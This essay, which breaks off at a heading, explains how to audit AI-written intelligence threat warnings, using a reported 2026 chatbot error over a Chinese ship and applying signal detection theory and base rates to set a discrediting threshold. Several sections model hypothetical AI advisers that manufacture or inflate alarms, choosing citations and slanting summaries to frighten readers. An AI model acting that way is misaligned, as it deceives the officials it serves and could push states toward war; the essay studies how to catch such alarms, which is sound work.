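# Setting the threshold for discrediting an AI system's threat warnings

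## What an audit of an AI threat warning has to decide

States watch their rivals for signs of arming, mobilisation or attack, and some now hand part of that work to artificial intelligence (AI). The systems are often large language models, the kind of program that runs a chatbot. They read intercepts, news and reports, and write assessments. When such a system warns of a danger, someone has to audit the warning, that is, judge whether it is credible, before leaders act on it. The audit can accept a false alarm or reject a real warning, and an auditor who guards harder against one mistake will make more of the other if the evidence stays the same.

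### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, and the mistake came from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

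Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, from government databases, and it misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent the report out. It looked the same as the reports that the officers who received it were used to trusting.

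The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, learned that AI had helped write it, and found the error. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

The account is open to question because it rests entirely on sources CNN did not name. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that four sources described the move to intercept and two described armed personnel preparing to board. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* reports that a Pentagon official neither confirmed nor denied the story, saying that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to verifying what it receives. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons,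 have asked for investigations by the inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failure. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying.

As far as is known, the chatbot misread its material. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone had set it to frighten its readers, or that it tended to do so on its own. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has said which checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation, or whether the analyst knew about the misreading.

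### How AI gets into threat assessment

Firms were selling this kind of help to US agencies well before the Iran war. Fortune (2024) reported that Primer AI listed two unnamed intelligence agencies as customers and offered software that searches social media and other sources in 100 languages for early signs of breaking events. Microsoft was by then offering OpenAI's GPT-4 for top-secret networks, though the product still needed accreditation for classified work.

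In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an "AI Acceleration Strategy", which aims to give some three million military and civilian personnel access to AI models at every level of classification. TechRadar reports that the department later said more than 1.3 million people had used its own platform, GenAI.mil. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* quotes Hegseth's pitch for the platform, which included deep research and document formatting. The analyst used AI for two similar jobs, although nobody has established that the tool was GenAI.mil.

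AI also helped choose targets in Iran. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* describes tools such as Anthropic's Claude sifting satellite and signals data to flag possible targets for commanders. Flagging a target differs from warning of a threat, but both use much the same data. There is little public evidence about AI's role in nuclear matters. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* mentions an internal Pentagon memo which suggested that the department was using Anthropic's systems in work on nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, but it is unclear what the systems do there.

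US officials told CNN that parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under different safety standards, and have no common rules for verifying AI-generated information before it is used in an operational decision. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) had already complained in March that the January strategy did not address governance.

States have promised human control over the decision to launch, which comes after the threat warning. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a non-binding agreement that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. A president who believed an AI-written warning and personally gave the order would have kept to that agreement. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, writing in June 2025 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), count just over half of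 the nine nuclear-armed states as having said explicitly that they intend to keep humans in control of nuclear use. A 2022 working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States comes closest to covering threat warnings. It promises human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and a threat assessment plainly informs such a decision. But Shanahan (2025) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the paper does not mention AI, and that the same language appeared in a draft of a later US declaration on military AI but not in the final text.

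### Whether leaders would rely on it

Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, argues that the worry about AI and nuclear decisions is mostly misplaced because no leader would hand such a decision to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgement. His reasons are mainly political. He says leaders are confident in themselves, and voters would punish one who proposed giving AI that role. He cites a figure of 3% for the share of Americans who think people should trust AI information even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian rulers, he argues, guard their authority even more closely, and in China only one man has the power to order a launch. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which mentioned nuclear decisions. He is responding to headlines about war games in which language models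 readily used nuclear weapons, and he thinks no government will set up the arrangement those games simulate.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan agrees that humans must make the decision, but he sees danger earlier in the process. By the time a leader chooses, sensors, intelligence systems and analysts' chatbots have already shaped the information the leader sees, and the leader may not know that AI was involved. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, gets worse when time is short. SIPRI adds that an opaque recommendation from a decision-support system can make a decision-maker more likely to act. Leo Keay, in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, also argues that AI mainly affects how people think about escalation, but he is much more hopeful. He expects models that map out many possible paths of a crisis to help leaders test their assumptions.

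These positions conflict less than they seem to. Singer grants that AI can add to misperception through hallucination (fluent but false output) and deliberate fakes, and he notes that US and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images. He also grants that leaders in a hurry tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. The positions still differ on whether a leader's confidence in their own judgement is any protection when AI supplied the facts they are judging.

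The ship report suggests that it is weak protection. No officer deferred to a machine; as far as the accounts show, the officers thought they were reading ordinary intelligence. The case also gives Singer some support. It involved a boarding party, not a nuclear launch, and people did stop to check before the boarding, as he might expect when the stakes rise. Nobody can tell from one near miss how often the check would come in time.

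Evidence from outside the military is suggestive at best. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton in which people using language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results, and went along with the model even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Heads of state may be different, though one has reportedly asked a chatbot about a foreign operation. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* covers a letter in which two House Democrats cite press reports that Donald Trump spent hours in December 2025 talking to the chatbot Grok, and asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Asking for its opinion doesn't show that he deferred to it, still less that a president would defer to a chatbot over a nuclear strike.

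Shanahan's view is the better working assumption for an auditor because it requires only that AI-written text reach a reader who takes it seriously. It also shows that an audit can't begin until somebody knows AI was involved. In the ship case, officials learned this only at the last moment. Shanahan wants US national security leaders to require explicit disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear planning.

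### Three kinds of alarm, four outcomes

An alarm from an AI system may be a *true warning*, which reflects a worsening situation. It may be a *manufactured alarm*, which the AI raises or exaggerates beyond what its evidence supports in order to cause alarm. Or it may be an *honest error*, a mistaken alarm that the AI did not aim to produce, for example because it misread a document. On the available evidence, the ship report was an honest error.

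"Aims" means that training, instructions or tampering has left the system disposed to produce alarm for its effect on the reader, so that it would keep doing so even when the evidence was poor. The word need not imply an inner life. If a foreign intelligence service plants forged documents and the AI faithfully reports their contents, the alarm counts as an honest error, because the intent to deceive was the service's and not the AI's.

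The difference matters to an auditor because going back to the documents, as officials did with the ship, usually exposes an honest error but may not expose an attempt to alarm. A system that aims to alarm may also have chosen which documents to cite and slanted its summaries of them.

An audit of whether an alarm was manufactured ends by accepting the alarm or discrediting it, though the auditor may first hold it while making inquiries. Either verdict can apply to a true warning or a manufactured alarm, so there are four possible outcomes.

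| | The audit accepts the alarm | The audit discredits the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **True warning** | Correct acceptance: the state learns of a real danger | *Wrongful discrediting*: the state misses a real danger |
| **Manufactured alarm** | *Wrongful acceptance*: the state may act on a false alarm | Correct discrediting: the state avoids a false alarm |

The two errors are easy to confuse because the AI checks for danger, while the audit checks whether the AI's warning was manufactured. If the audit finds that a true warning was manufactured, the audit has made a false positive, but the result for the state is a missed warning, which is a false negative. If the audit fails to detect a manufactured warning, the audit has made a false negative, but the state gets a false alarm. An official who asks for fewer false positives could therefore want an audit that discredits warnings less readily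 or a warning system that raises fewer alarms, which are opposite policies. Calling the first error "wrongful discrediting" and the second "wrongful acceptance" avoids this confusion.

Since the ship story, most of the pressure has been to prevent false warnings. In the letter that Gulf News quotes, the three senators wrote that strong standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". They are worried about lethal action based on false information, which is reasonable if the reports are accurate. But the surest way to meet their standard, taken literally, is to send out no AI-assisted warnings, not even true ones. A workable rule also has to account for the harm of wrongly discrediting a warning. Under such a rule, the audit rejects a warning when the probability that it was manufactured exceeds a *discrediting threshold*. Where that threshold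 should lie depends on how common genuine danger is and how much harm each kind of error does.

### Whether to trust the source and whether the danger is real

The audit's verdict is about the warning, not the danger itself. The danger may be real even if the warning is discredited, and a warning can pass the audit even if there is no danger.

Officials who accept a warning because it was not manufactured may still be acting on an error. If they had asked only whether the chatbot was aiming to alarm, they would have found no sign of it and passed the ship report, and the boarding might well have gone ahead. In a made-up example, 100 alarms consist of 20 true warnings, 50 honest errors and 30 manufactured alarms, and only the true warnings reflect a real danger. A perfect audit for manufacture rejects exactly the 30 manufactured alarms and passes the other 70, of which only 20, or 29%, reflect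 a real danger. Even though the audit works perfectly, a leader who treats its approval as confirmation will be wrong more than two times in three. Catching the 50 honest errors takes ordinary fact-checking of the documents, the translation and the cargo manifest.

Discrediting an alarm does not rule out the danger either. Officials might put the chance of an attack this month at one in fifty before an AI raises an alarm, then discover that the AI would have raised it whatever the facts were. The alarm is then no evidence of an attack, so their estimate returns to one in fifty. Similarly, once officials knew that the chatbot had misidentified the ship's cargo, they lost the reason it had given them to suspect the ship, but that discovery alone could not show that the hold was harmless.

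A manufactured alarm can also have a real danger behind it. If a rival moves two brigades to the border and the AI reports ten in order to cause alarm, the audit should reject the assessment, but someone should still monitor the two brigades.

Leaders therefore need a second number, the *response threshold*, which is the probability of genuine danger above which they take a given action. It varies with the action. A small chance of danger may justify another satellite pass, but putting armed men aboard a Chinese ship would require a far larger one. The discrediting threshold does not vary with the action, because it determines only whether the alarm counts as evidence.

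An audit has to decide whether the AI manufactured the alarm and whether the danger is real. These questions are related, because independent signs of a build-up make an alarm about a build-up more likely to be true, and an auditor should take those signs into account. But officials may wrongly treat the answer to one question as the answer to the other. They may accept an unchecked assessment because the week is tense, or stop watching for danger because an assessment turned out to be bad. An auditor can guard against both mistakes by reporting the probability that the AI manufactured the alarm separately from the strength of the case for danger without the AI's assessment.

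## How prior odds and error costs set the threshold

Suppose an auditor concludes that an alarm is 40% likely to be manufactured. Whether to discredit it depends on how much harm would come from discrediting a genuine alarm and how much from trusting a manufactured one. The 40% estimate depends partly on how common manufactured alarms are. Signal detection theory treats this base rate and the two harms separately, and combines them in a short formula.

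### Signal detection theory

Radar operators in the Second World War had to pick out the faint echoes of aircraft from clutter on their screens. In the 1950s, the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan developed a general theory of this problem. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of an ideal detector, and their colleague Spike Tanner applied it to human perception.

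The theory puts the evidence in each case on a single scale. Aircraft tend to score higher than clutter, but the two ranges overlap, so the operator has to choose a cutoff and report an aircraft whenever the score exceeds it. Lowering the cutoff raises both the *hit rate* (the share of real aircraft that the operator reports) and the *false-alarm rate* (the share of clutter that the operator reports as aircraft).

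An audit looks for signs that a warning was manufactured, such as a citation that does not support its claim or a summary that leaves out every reassuring fact. The hit rate is the share of manufactured warnings that the audit discredits, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true warnings that it discredits.

The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cutoff. Guessing produces a diagonal line, because a guesser discredits true warnings and manufactured alarms at the same rate. Better evidence bends the curve towards the top left corner, where the audit would discredit every manufactured alarm and no true warning.

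*Discriminability*, written d′, is one measure of how far the curve bends. It is the distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the evidence is worthless. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, work through a case with d′ = 2. If an auditor with that discriminability scored a random manufactured alarm and a random true warning, the manufactured one would score higher 92% of the time.

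An auditor who changes the cutoff moves along the same curve, and needs better evidence to raise it. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes a study of general radiologists reading mammograms. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 20% of the benign cases, the radiologists caught 67% of the cancers. They then read the same images with a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. With that help, they could catch 80% of the cancers while still flagging 20% of the benign cases, or catch 67% while flagging only 8%. Without it, they could have caught 80% only by lowering the cutoff and flagging more benign cases.

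### McClelland's case for using it in intelligence

McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, argues that intelligence agencies should score their analysts this way. He complains that the public judges the agencies on a few spectacular failures, mainly the missed attacks of 11 September 2001 and the false claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. So few cases cannot show whether a new method of analysis works. The percentage of correct calls would not help much either, because an analyst who never warns of a rare event is nearly always right.

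Scoring requires analysts to state a probability, and McClelland found that they often don't. The unclassified National Intelligence Estimates he searched came with a standard page defining words such as "unlikely" and "probably", but the estimates themselves seldom used those words. They more often used "could", and no outcome can prove that something could not have happened.

McClelland also suspects that a well-publicised mistake changes the cutoff without improving anyone's ability to tell real threats from false ones. US intelligence agencies missed the September 11 attacks and then raised a false alarm about Iraq. In May 1987 the crew of the USS *Stark* did not treat an Iraqi jet as hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Experiments show that people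 shift their cutoffs when the costs of the errors change. The historical pairs are much weaker evidence because the first error may not have caused the second, and McClelland presents the link as speculation.

McClelland's evidence that keeping score improves performance comes from other fields. Dutch weather forecasters became much more accurate in the year after they first saw their scores. Bloodstream infections in intensive care fell by 31 to 43% during the 1990s in hospitals that took part in a national scheme for comparing infection rates. But forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, and McClelland accepts that intelligence work is harder because it lacks such quick, clear feedback. Auditing an AI's motives is probably harder still, since officials may never learn whether a given alarm was manufactured. He suggests simulated tournaments as a possible substitute for proper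 trials. An agency could run one for auditors, using alarms whose origin it already knew.

### Deriving the threshold

Let D be how much worse off the state is for discrediting a true warning than for accepting it, and let A be how much worse off it is for accepting a false warning than for discrediting it. If the warning comes too late to change anything, D is small even when the danger is terrible. Kaivanto and Steel make the same point about a grave disease with no treatment, where a missed diagnosis may do little extra harm.

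Assume that ordinary fact-checking has already removed the honest errors, so that every remaining alarm is either true or manufactured. Let p be the probability that this one is manufactured. An auditor who discredits it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × D. An auditor who accepts it makes a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of p × A. Discrediting is the cheaper choice when

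p × A > (1 − p) × D,

which rearranges to

**p > D / (A + D).**

The discrediting threshold is the probability of manufacture above which an auditor should discredit an alarm. It is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, 67% if wrongful discrediting is twice as bad as wrongful acceptance, and 90% if it is nine times as bad. An auditor who puts the probability of manufacture at 40% should discredit the alarm only if wrongful discrediting is less than two thirds as bad as wrongful acceptance.

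The rule can also be written so that the new evidence stands apart from what the auditor believed beforehand. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a finding is if the alarm is manufactured than if it is true. By Bayes' rule, the odds of manufacture after the finding equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Since a probability of D/(A + D) is the same as odds of D to A, the auditor should discredit when

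**likelihood ratio > prior odds of a true warning × D/A.**

The *prior odds of a true warning* are the number of true warnings for every manufactured one. If there are four, and discrediting a true warning is as bad as accepting a manufactured one, the evidence has to be more than four times as probable if the warning was manufactured as if it was true before the auditor discredits it.

Swets and colleagues give a general form of this rule and trace it to a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. They also note that the likelihood ratio at the cutoff equals the slope of the ROC curve at that point. Where the slope is 4, loosening the cutoff slightly catches four more percentage points of the manufactured alarms for each additional percentage point of true warnings lost. The slope falls as the auditor keeps loosening the cutoff, and the best place to stop is where the additional manufactured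 alarms caught are no longer worth the additional true warnings lost.

Prior odds can move the cutoff a long way. Kaivanto and Steel show this with a tuberculosis test of d′ = 1, using a 1971 estimate that a false positive costs 1/400 as much as a missed case. At the prevalence they use for the United States, 0.05%, a doctor should diagnose the disease only when the result is at least five times as probable in a sick person as in a healthy one. At Romania's 0.12%, the figure drops to about two. At the 0.87% prevalence in Zambia's Lusaka province, it is 0.28, so the doctor should diagnose the disease even when the result points mildly towards health. The best cutoff wrongly flags 1.6% of healthy people in the United States, 10% in Romania and 78% in Lusaka. Kaivanto and Steel hold the costs constant across the three places, which is unrealistic but isolates the effect of prevalence.

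### An example with three sets of costs

Suppose that 20% of the alarms reaching an audit are manufactured and 80% are true, so the prior odds of a true warning are 4 to 1. The audit scores each alarm for signs of manufacture. True warnings score 0 on average and manufactured alarms score 2. Both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so the averages are two standard deviations apart (d′ = 2).

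With these curves, the best cutoff is d′/2 + ln(L)/d′, where L is the likelihood ratio the rule requires and ln is the natural logarithm. If wrongful acceptance costs 10 and wrongful discrediting costs 5, L is 4 × 5/10 = 2 and the cutoff is 1.35. About 9% of true warnings score above that, and about 26% of manufactured alarms score below it. The other rows differ only in the costs used.

| Costs | Discrediting threshold | Likelihood ratio required | True warnings discredited | Manufactured alarms passed |
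|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 10, D = 5 | 33% | 2 | 9% | 26% |
| A = D | 50% | 4 | 4.5% | 38% |
| A = 5, D = 10 | 67% | 8 | 2% | 52% |

Given those costs, the audit in the bottom row performs as well as the evidence allows, even though it passes more than half of all manufactured alarms. Tightening it would catch more of them, but the loss of true warnings would outweigh that gain.

Of every 1,000 alarms, 800 are true and 200 are manufactured. The audit in the top row discredits 71 of the true warnings and 149 of the manufactured alarms. Nearly a third of the alarms it discredits are therefore true, although it discredits only 9% of true warnings. The audit in the bottom row discredits just 17 true warnings but passes 103 manufactured alarms.

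A d′ of 2 may be optimistic. Scurich, John and Burns, in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, apply the same formula to airport screening and collect published values for comparison. These include 0.8 for eyewitness identification of faces, 1.0 for tornado forecasting, 2.0 for the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, and estimates from 1.5 to 2.7 for the polygraph. They note that commonly used tests mostly fall between 1 and 2 and that values of 3 or more are rare. The polygraph may be the closest comparison, since it is also used to detect an intention to deceive, but Swets and colleagues warn that its accuracy is hard to establish because courts can convict the wrong person and confessions can be false.

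If d′ were only 1, the best cutoff for the costs in the top row would produce more errors of both kinds, discrediting 12% of true warnings and passing 58% of manufactured alarms. The auditor could reduce one kind of error by choosing another cutoff, but that would increase the other.

### What a verdict on the adviser says about the danger

The first example covered only whether an alarm was manufactured. A second, also illustrative, shows how that affects the probability of danger. A state consults many AI advisers, 10% of which inflate threats. The situation deteriorates in 5% of the periods they report on. An honest adviser sounds an alarm in 80% of the periods when the danger is real and, by mistake, in 5% of quiet ones. An inflating adviser sounds an alarm in 90% of periods of either kind. Over 20,000 reports, the advisers would sound the following numbers of alarms.

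| | Alarms with real danger | Alarms without | Share with real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advisers | 720 | 855 | 46% |
| Inflating advisers | 90 | 1,710 | 5% |
| All advisers | 810 | 2,565 | 24% |

Before any audit, an alarm raises the probability of danger from 5% to 24%. If the audit shows the adviser is honest, the probability rises to 46%. If it shows the adviser inflates threats, the probability returns to the 5% base rate, because such an adviser sounds the alarm equally often in dangerous and quiet periods.

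The probability returns to exactly 5% only if the two rates are equal. If an inflating adviser sounded the alarm in 95% of dangerous periods and 85% of quiet ones, its alarm would still carry a little information, and the probability of danger after an alarm would be 5.6%. If officials have other evidence of a build-up, the probability returns to their estimate based on that evidence rather than to 5%.

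Even an honest adviser's alarm is more likely to be wrong than right here, because quiet periods outnumber real threats by so much that a 5% error rate produces 855 honest errors. McClelland gives a similar example, in which a company tests 1,000 employees for drugs. Twenty of them are users, and the test detects 95% of users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 68 people, of whom only 19 (28%) use drugs.

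The audit can still change what leaders ought to do. Suppose their response threshold is 30% for putting forces on alert and 10% for ordering an extra satellite pass. The alarm alone justifies the satellite pass but not the alert. With an audit, the alarm justifies both if the adviser is shown to be honest, and neither if it is shown to inflate threats. An audit that only makes honesty likely has a smaller effect. If a 20% chance remains that the adviser inflates threats, the probability of danger is about 38%.

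The formula needs the odds among alarms, not among advisers. In the example, only 10% of the advisers inflate, but they sound the alarm so often that they produce 1,800 of the 3,375 alarms, or 53%. Once fact-checking has removed the 855 honest errors, 720 true warnings remain against 1,800 manufactured alarms, so the prior odds of a true warning are 0.4. With equal costs, the auditor should therefore discredit an alarm unless the evidence favours a true warning by at least 2.5 to 1. An auditor could easily reason that nine advisers in ten are honest and put in prior odds of 9, but would then demand evidence more than 20 times as strong as the rule requires before discrediting an alarm.

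The base rate of deterioration affects the cutoff in the same way. If the danger were real in only 1% of periods, honest advisers would give 144 true warnings instead of 720, while the inflating advisers would still produce 1,800 alarms. The evidence would have to favour a true warning by 12.5 to 1. When real danger is rarer, a larger share of alarms comes from advisers who would have sounded them anyway, so an auditor who is unsure of the base rate can't be sure where to put the cutoff.

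### Whether unmeasurable costs defeat the rule

A critic could fairly say that the formula presents a guess as a calculation, because it requires the costs of missing a real attack and of acting on a false warning, and nobody knows either. Even in medicine, where the outcomes are far more familiar, decision-makers are often unable or reluctant to state the ratio of benefits to harms behind their thresholds, or are unaware of it (Herzog, 2016, *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*). Scurich and colleagues call the choice of trade-off "an inherently subjective value judgment".

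The auditor needs to judge only how much worse one error is than the other, because the threshold depends on the ratio of their costs. If both errors are a thousand times worse than the auditor supposed, the threshold stays the same. The comparison is still hard when one error might start a war and the other might lead to defeat in one.

An auditor who sets a threshold is judging how bad each error is relative to the other, even if the auditor never states that judgement. Discrediting alarms whenever they are more likely than not to be manufactured implies that the two errors are equally bad, while waiting for 95% certainty implies that wrongful discrediting is 19 times as bad as wrongful acceptance. *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology* gives a medical example, in which patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung cannot have the definitive test because they are allergic to the dye.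 Many physicians say they would start treatment if the chance of a clot were as low as 5 to 10%. This implies that a missed clot is 9 to 19 times as bad as needless treatment, even if the physicians have never put it that way. Scurich and colleagues argue that aviation security already relies on such unstated assumptions, and that not everyone affected would accept them.

This reply is correct, but it doesn't measure what the person who chose the threshold actually valued. Kaivanto and Steel describe the implied values as a rational reconstruction, meaning the values that would justify the threshold, and the person who chose it may have been following habit. It also isn't always possible to work out the ratio from the rule alone. This is easy when the rule is a probability of manufacture, as in the cases above. But an agency might instead fix an error rate, which Swets and colleagues list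 as a recognised alternative, and decide that its audit may discredit at most 5% of true warnings.

With d′ = 2, that rule puts the cutoff at a likelihood ratio of 3.63. If 20% of alarms are manufactured, this cutoff implies that the two errors are about equally serious. If only 5% are manufactured, it implies that wrongful acceptance is about five times as serious as wrongful discrediting. If half are manufactured, it implies that wrongful discrediting is nearly four times as serious as wrongful acceptance. Fixing an error rate therefore leaves this judgement implicit, and an agency that kept its 5% rule while manufactured alarms became more common would in effect change its judgement without deciding to.

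How precisely officials need to know the cost ratio D/A depends on how widely they disagree about it. If officials in the first example agree only that it lies between one half and two, using the equal-cost cutoff raises their expected losses by at most 9% compared with knowing the true ratio, so rough agreement is enough. But if one official thinks wrongful discrediting is 100 times worse and another thinks wrongful acceptance is 100 times worse, their thresholds are 99% and 1%, and almost any alarm will fall between them. The formula cannot settle that dispute, and more evidence about the AI is unlikely to, because the officials disagree about costs. An alarm also doesn't always need an immediate verdict. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for doctors, with further testing between them, and an auditor can likewise hold an alarm for checking.

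Officials who are unsure of a cost should average the possible costs before working out the cutoff. Averaging the cutoffs instead gives a different answer. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) shows this with the example of someone deciding whether to cycle to work when it might rain. In the audit, suppose D is 5 and A is equally likely to be 2 or 18. Using the average A of 10 gives a cutoff that discredits about 9% of true warnings, as before. Averaging the separate cutoffs for the two values of A would discredit only about 5.5%, and would let too many manufactured alarms through. Averaging the costs assumes that leaders want to minimise the average loss. A government that cared more about avoiding the worst outcome would give the extreme costs extra weight.

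Writing the ratio down also has a practical benefit. Lynn and colleagues report that people in detection experiments do not readily adjust their cutoffs to the payoffs they face. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, participants set the threshold for a system that warned of faults, and every experimental group set it in the wrong place. The group that came closest had been told how likely a fault was when the system signalled one and when it did not. The participants were not intelligence officers, and setting a fault alarm is a much simpler task. Still, it seems unwise to leave the cost judgement to an auditor's instinct. The officials who set the ratio would probably do better if they saw its effects in the same form. With A = 10 and D = 5, for example, the audit discredits 220 of every 1,000 alarms, and 71 of those 220 are true.

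## The uncertain base rate of genuine deterioration

The examples so far assumed that the situation deteriorates in 5% of the periods on which AI advisers report. Nobody can look that figure up, and it depends on which events count as deterioration, which states are involved and how long the period is. For the most serious events, there are so few historical cases that experts' estimates of the rate differ by many orders of magnitude.

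### Disputes, crises, wars and nuclear use

Political scientists' broadest category of confrontation between states is the *militarized interstate dispute*, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Jones, Bremer and Singer (1996) counted more than 2,000 between 1816 and 1992. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, which continues the same collection, lists about 300 from 1993 to 2001.

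*International crises* are rarer. The main dataset, the International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16*, lists 512 between 1918 and 2021. Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld, whose book sets out the theory behind it, define a crisis as a situation in which leaders perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a raised chance of fighting. Wars are rarer still. The Correlates of War Project's list of interstate wars, which requires at least 1,000 battle deaths within a year, has 95 entries between 1816 and 2007. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) notes that states have used nuclear weapons in one conflict in the eighty years since they first had them.

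| Event | Count and period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Militarized disputes | About 300 in 1993–2001 | 33 |
| Militarized disputes | Over 2,000 in 1816–1992 | Over 11 |
| International crises | 512 in 1918–2021 | 4.9 |
| Interstate wars | 95 in 1816–2007 | 0.5 |
| Conflicts with nuclear use | 1 in 80 years | 0.0125 |

The highest rate in the table is more than 2,500 times the lowest. All of the rates are worldwide, but an auditor usually needs a rate for one rival over a few weeks. Dividing 4.9 crises a year by 12 gives 0.41 a month. If crises start independently, the chance that at least one begins somewhere in a given month is 1 − e^(−0.41), or 34%. That base rate would suit an AI that watched the whole world and warned only that some crisis was coming. For two states that have had five crises with each other in 50 years, the rate is about 0.8% a month.

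With only five cases in 50 years, a 95% confidence interval for the rivalry's monthly rate of genuine deterioration runs from about 0.3% to 1.9%, even if nothing about the rivalry has changed in that time.

Scholars also disagree about the counts. *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data* recommends removing 373 disputes, almost 15% of the total, either because no codable incident was found or because the case seemed to belong to another dispute. The count also depends on the unit, since the 300 or so disputes of 1993 to 2001 involved more than 500 pairs of states that acted against each other. But an error of 15% would matter little here, because lowering the base rate in the earlier example from 5% to 4.25% lowers the probability of danger after an alarm only from 24% to 21%. The choice between counting disputes and counting wars changes that probability far more.

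### Choosing the reference class

An auditor takes a rate from a set of past cases, called the *reference class*, which should match what the alarm claims. If the AI warns that a rival will attack within a month, the auditor wants the share of months in which that rival, or one much like it, has attacked. A rate for skirmishes would be too high and a rate for nuclear strikes too low. For the Chinese ship whose cargo a chatbot misidentified in 2026, the relevant rate was how often a vessel on such a route carries parts for a nuclear weapons programme, which no dataset of wars can supply.

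The reference class should also reflect when officials use the AI. If they ask for an assessment only in tense weeks, they need the base rate for tense weeks, which is probably well above the average for the whole year.

A narrow reference class fits the alarm better but contains fewer cases, and reasonable people disagree about its boundary. The Carnegie Endowment counts only a handful of crises since 1945 in which nuclear use was even remotely plausible. The Future of Life Institute describes a model by Seth Baum and Robert de Neufville based on 60 historical incidents that could have escalated to nuclear war. The two counts are based on different standards for a close call, so an official who wanted a low or a high base rate could choose the count that supported it.

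Refusing to use history doesn't avoid the problem. A forecaster with no relevant cases might treat all possible outcomes as equally likely, but then has to decide what those outcomes are. In an Effective Altruism Forum exchange about the risk of nuclear war over Ukraine, Peter and Josh point out that one could list containment on one battlefield, in one region, in the whole country and so on. Listing enough kinds of containment makes a large nuclear war look very unlikely before anyone has considered any evidence.

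Crisis data may also include cases that were not genuine deterioration. In a *one-sided crisis*, one state thinks it is in a crisis because of something its adversary said or did, while the adversary does not. The International Crisis Behavior Project reports that J. Joseph Hewitt and Wilkenfeld found 109 of these between 1918 and 1994. Some may have been real threats that the adversary did not recognise as a crisis. Others may have been misperceptions, and an auditor who counts those as genuine deterioration is using old false alarms to judge whether a new alarm is true.

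The base rate has to come from before the alarm, whatever reference class the auditor chooses. If an AI warns of an attack after reading about troop movements, and the auditor raises the base rate because of those movements, the evidence counts twice. Officials can fairly raise the base rate because of evidence the AI did not use, such as a report from an agent in the rival's capital.

### Why the past may be a poor guide

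Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, when a single country had them. Carnegie also notes that Japan did not know the weapons existed, so the United States could not have forced a surrender merely by threatening to use them. If an auditor excludes this case as irrelevant, there are no other cases of wartime nuclear use to consider.

Eighty years without nuclear use do not show that the rate is zero. If the chance were a constant 3.7% a year, a run that long would still happen about one time in 20. If it were 0.01% a year, such a run would be almost certain. The record is compatible with both rates, although one is 370 times the other.

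The rate has probably also changed over time, because states acquire weapons, sign treaties and let them lapse. A stable average can hide these changes. George Mason University's *International Crisis Behavior Project* describes an earlier version of the crisis dataset with 470 crises from 1918 to 2013, or 4.9 a year, the same rate as in the version that runs to 2021. That average covers a world war, the Cold War and its aftermath, so it is almost no help in judging how dangerous one particular rivalry is now.

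A long record gives more cases, but many of them come from conditions that no longer hold, while a short one is current but sparse. An auditor can start from the long-run rate and adjust it for known changes, but the adjustment is then a judgement about the future, which is what forecasters try to supply. (States' own reactions to alarms may change the rate as well.)

### Forecasts of nuclear war

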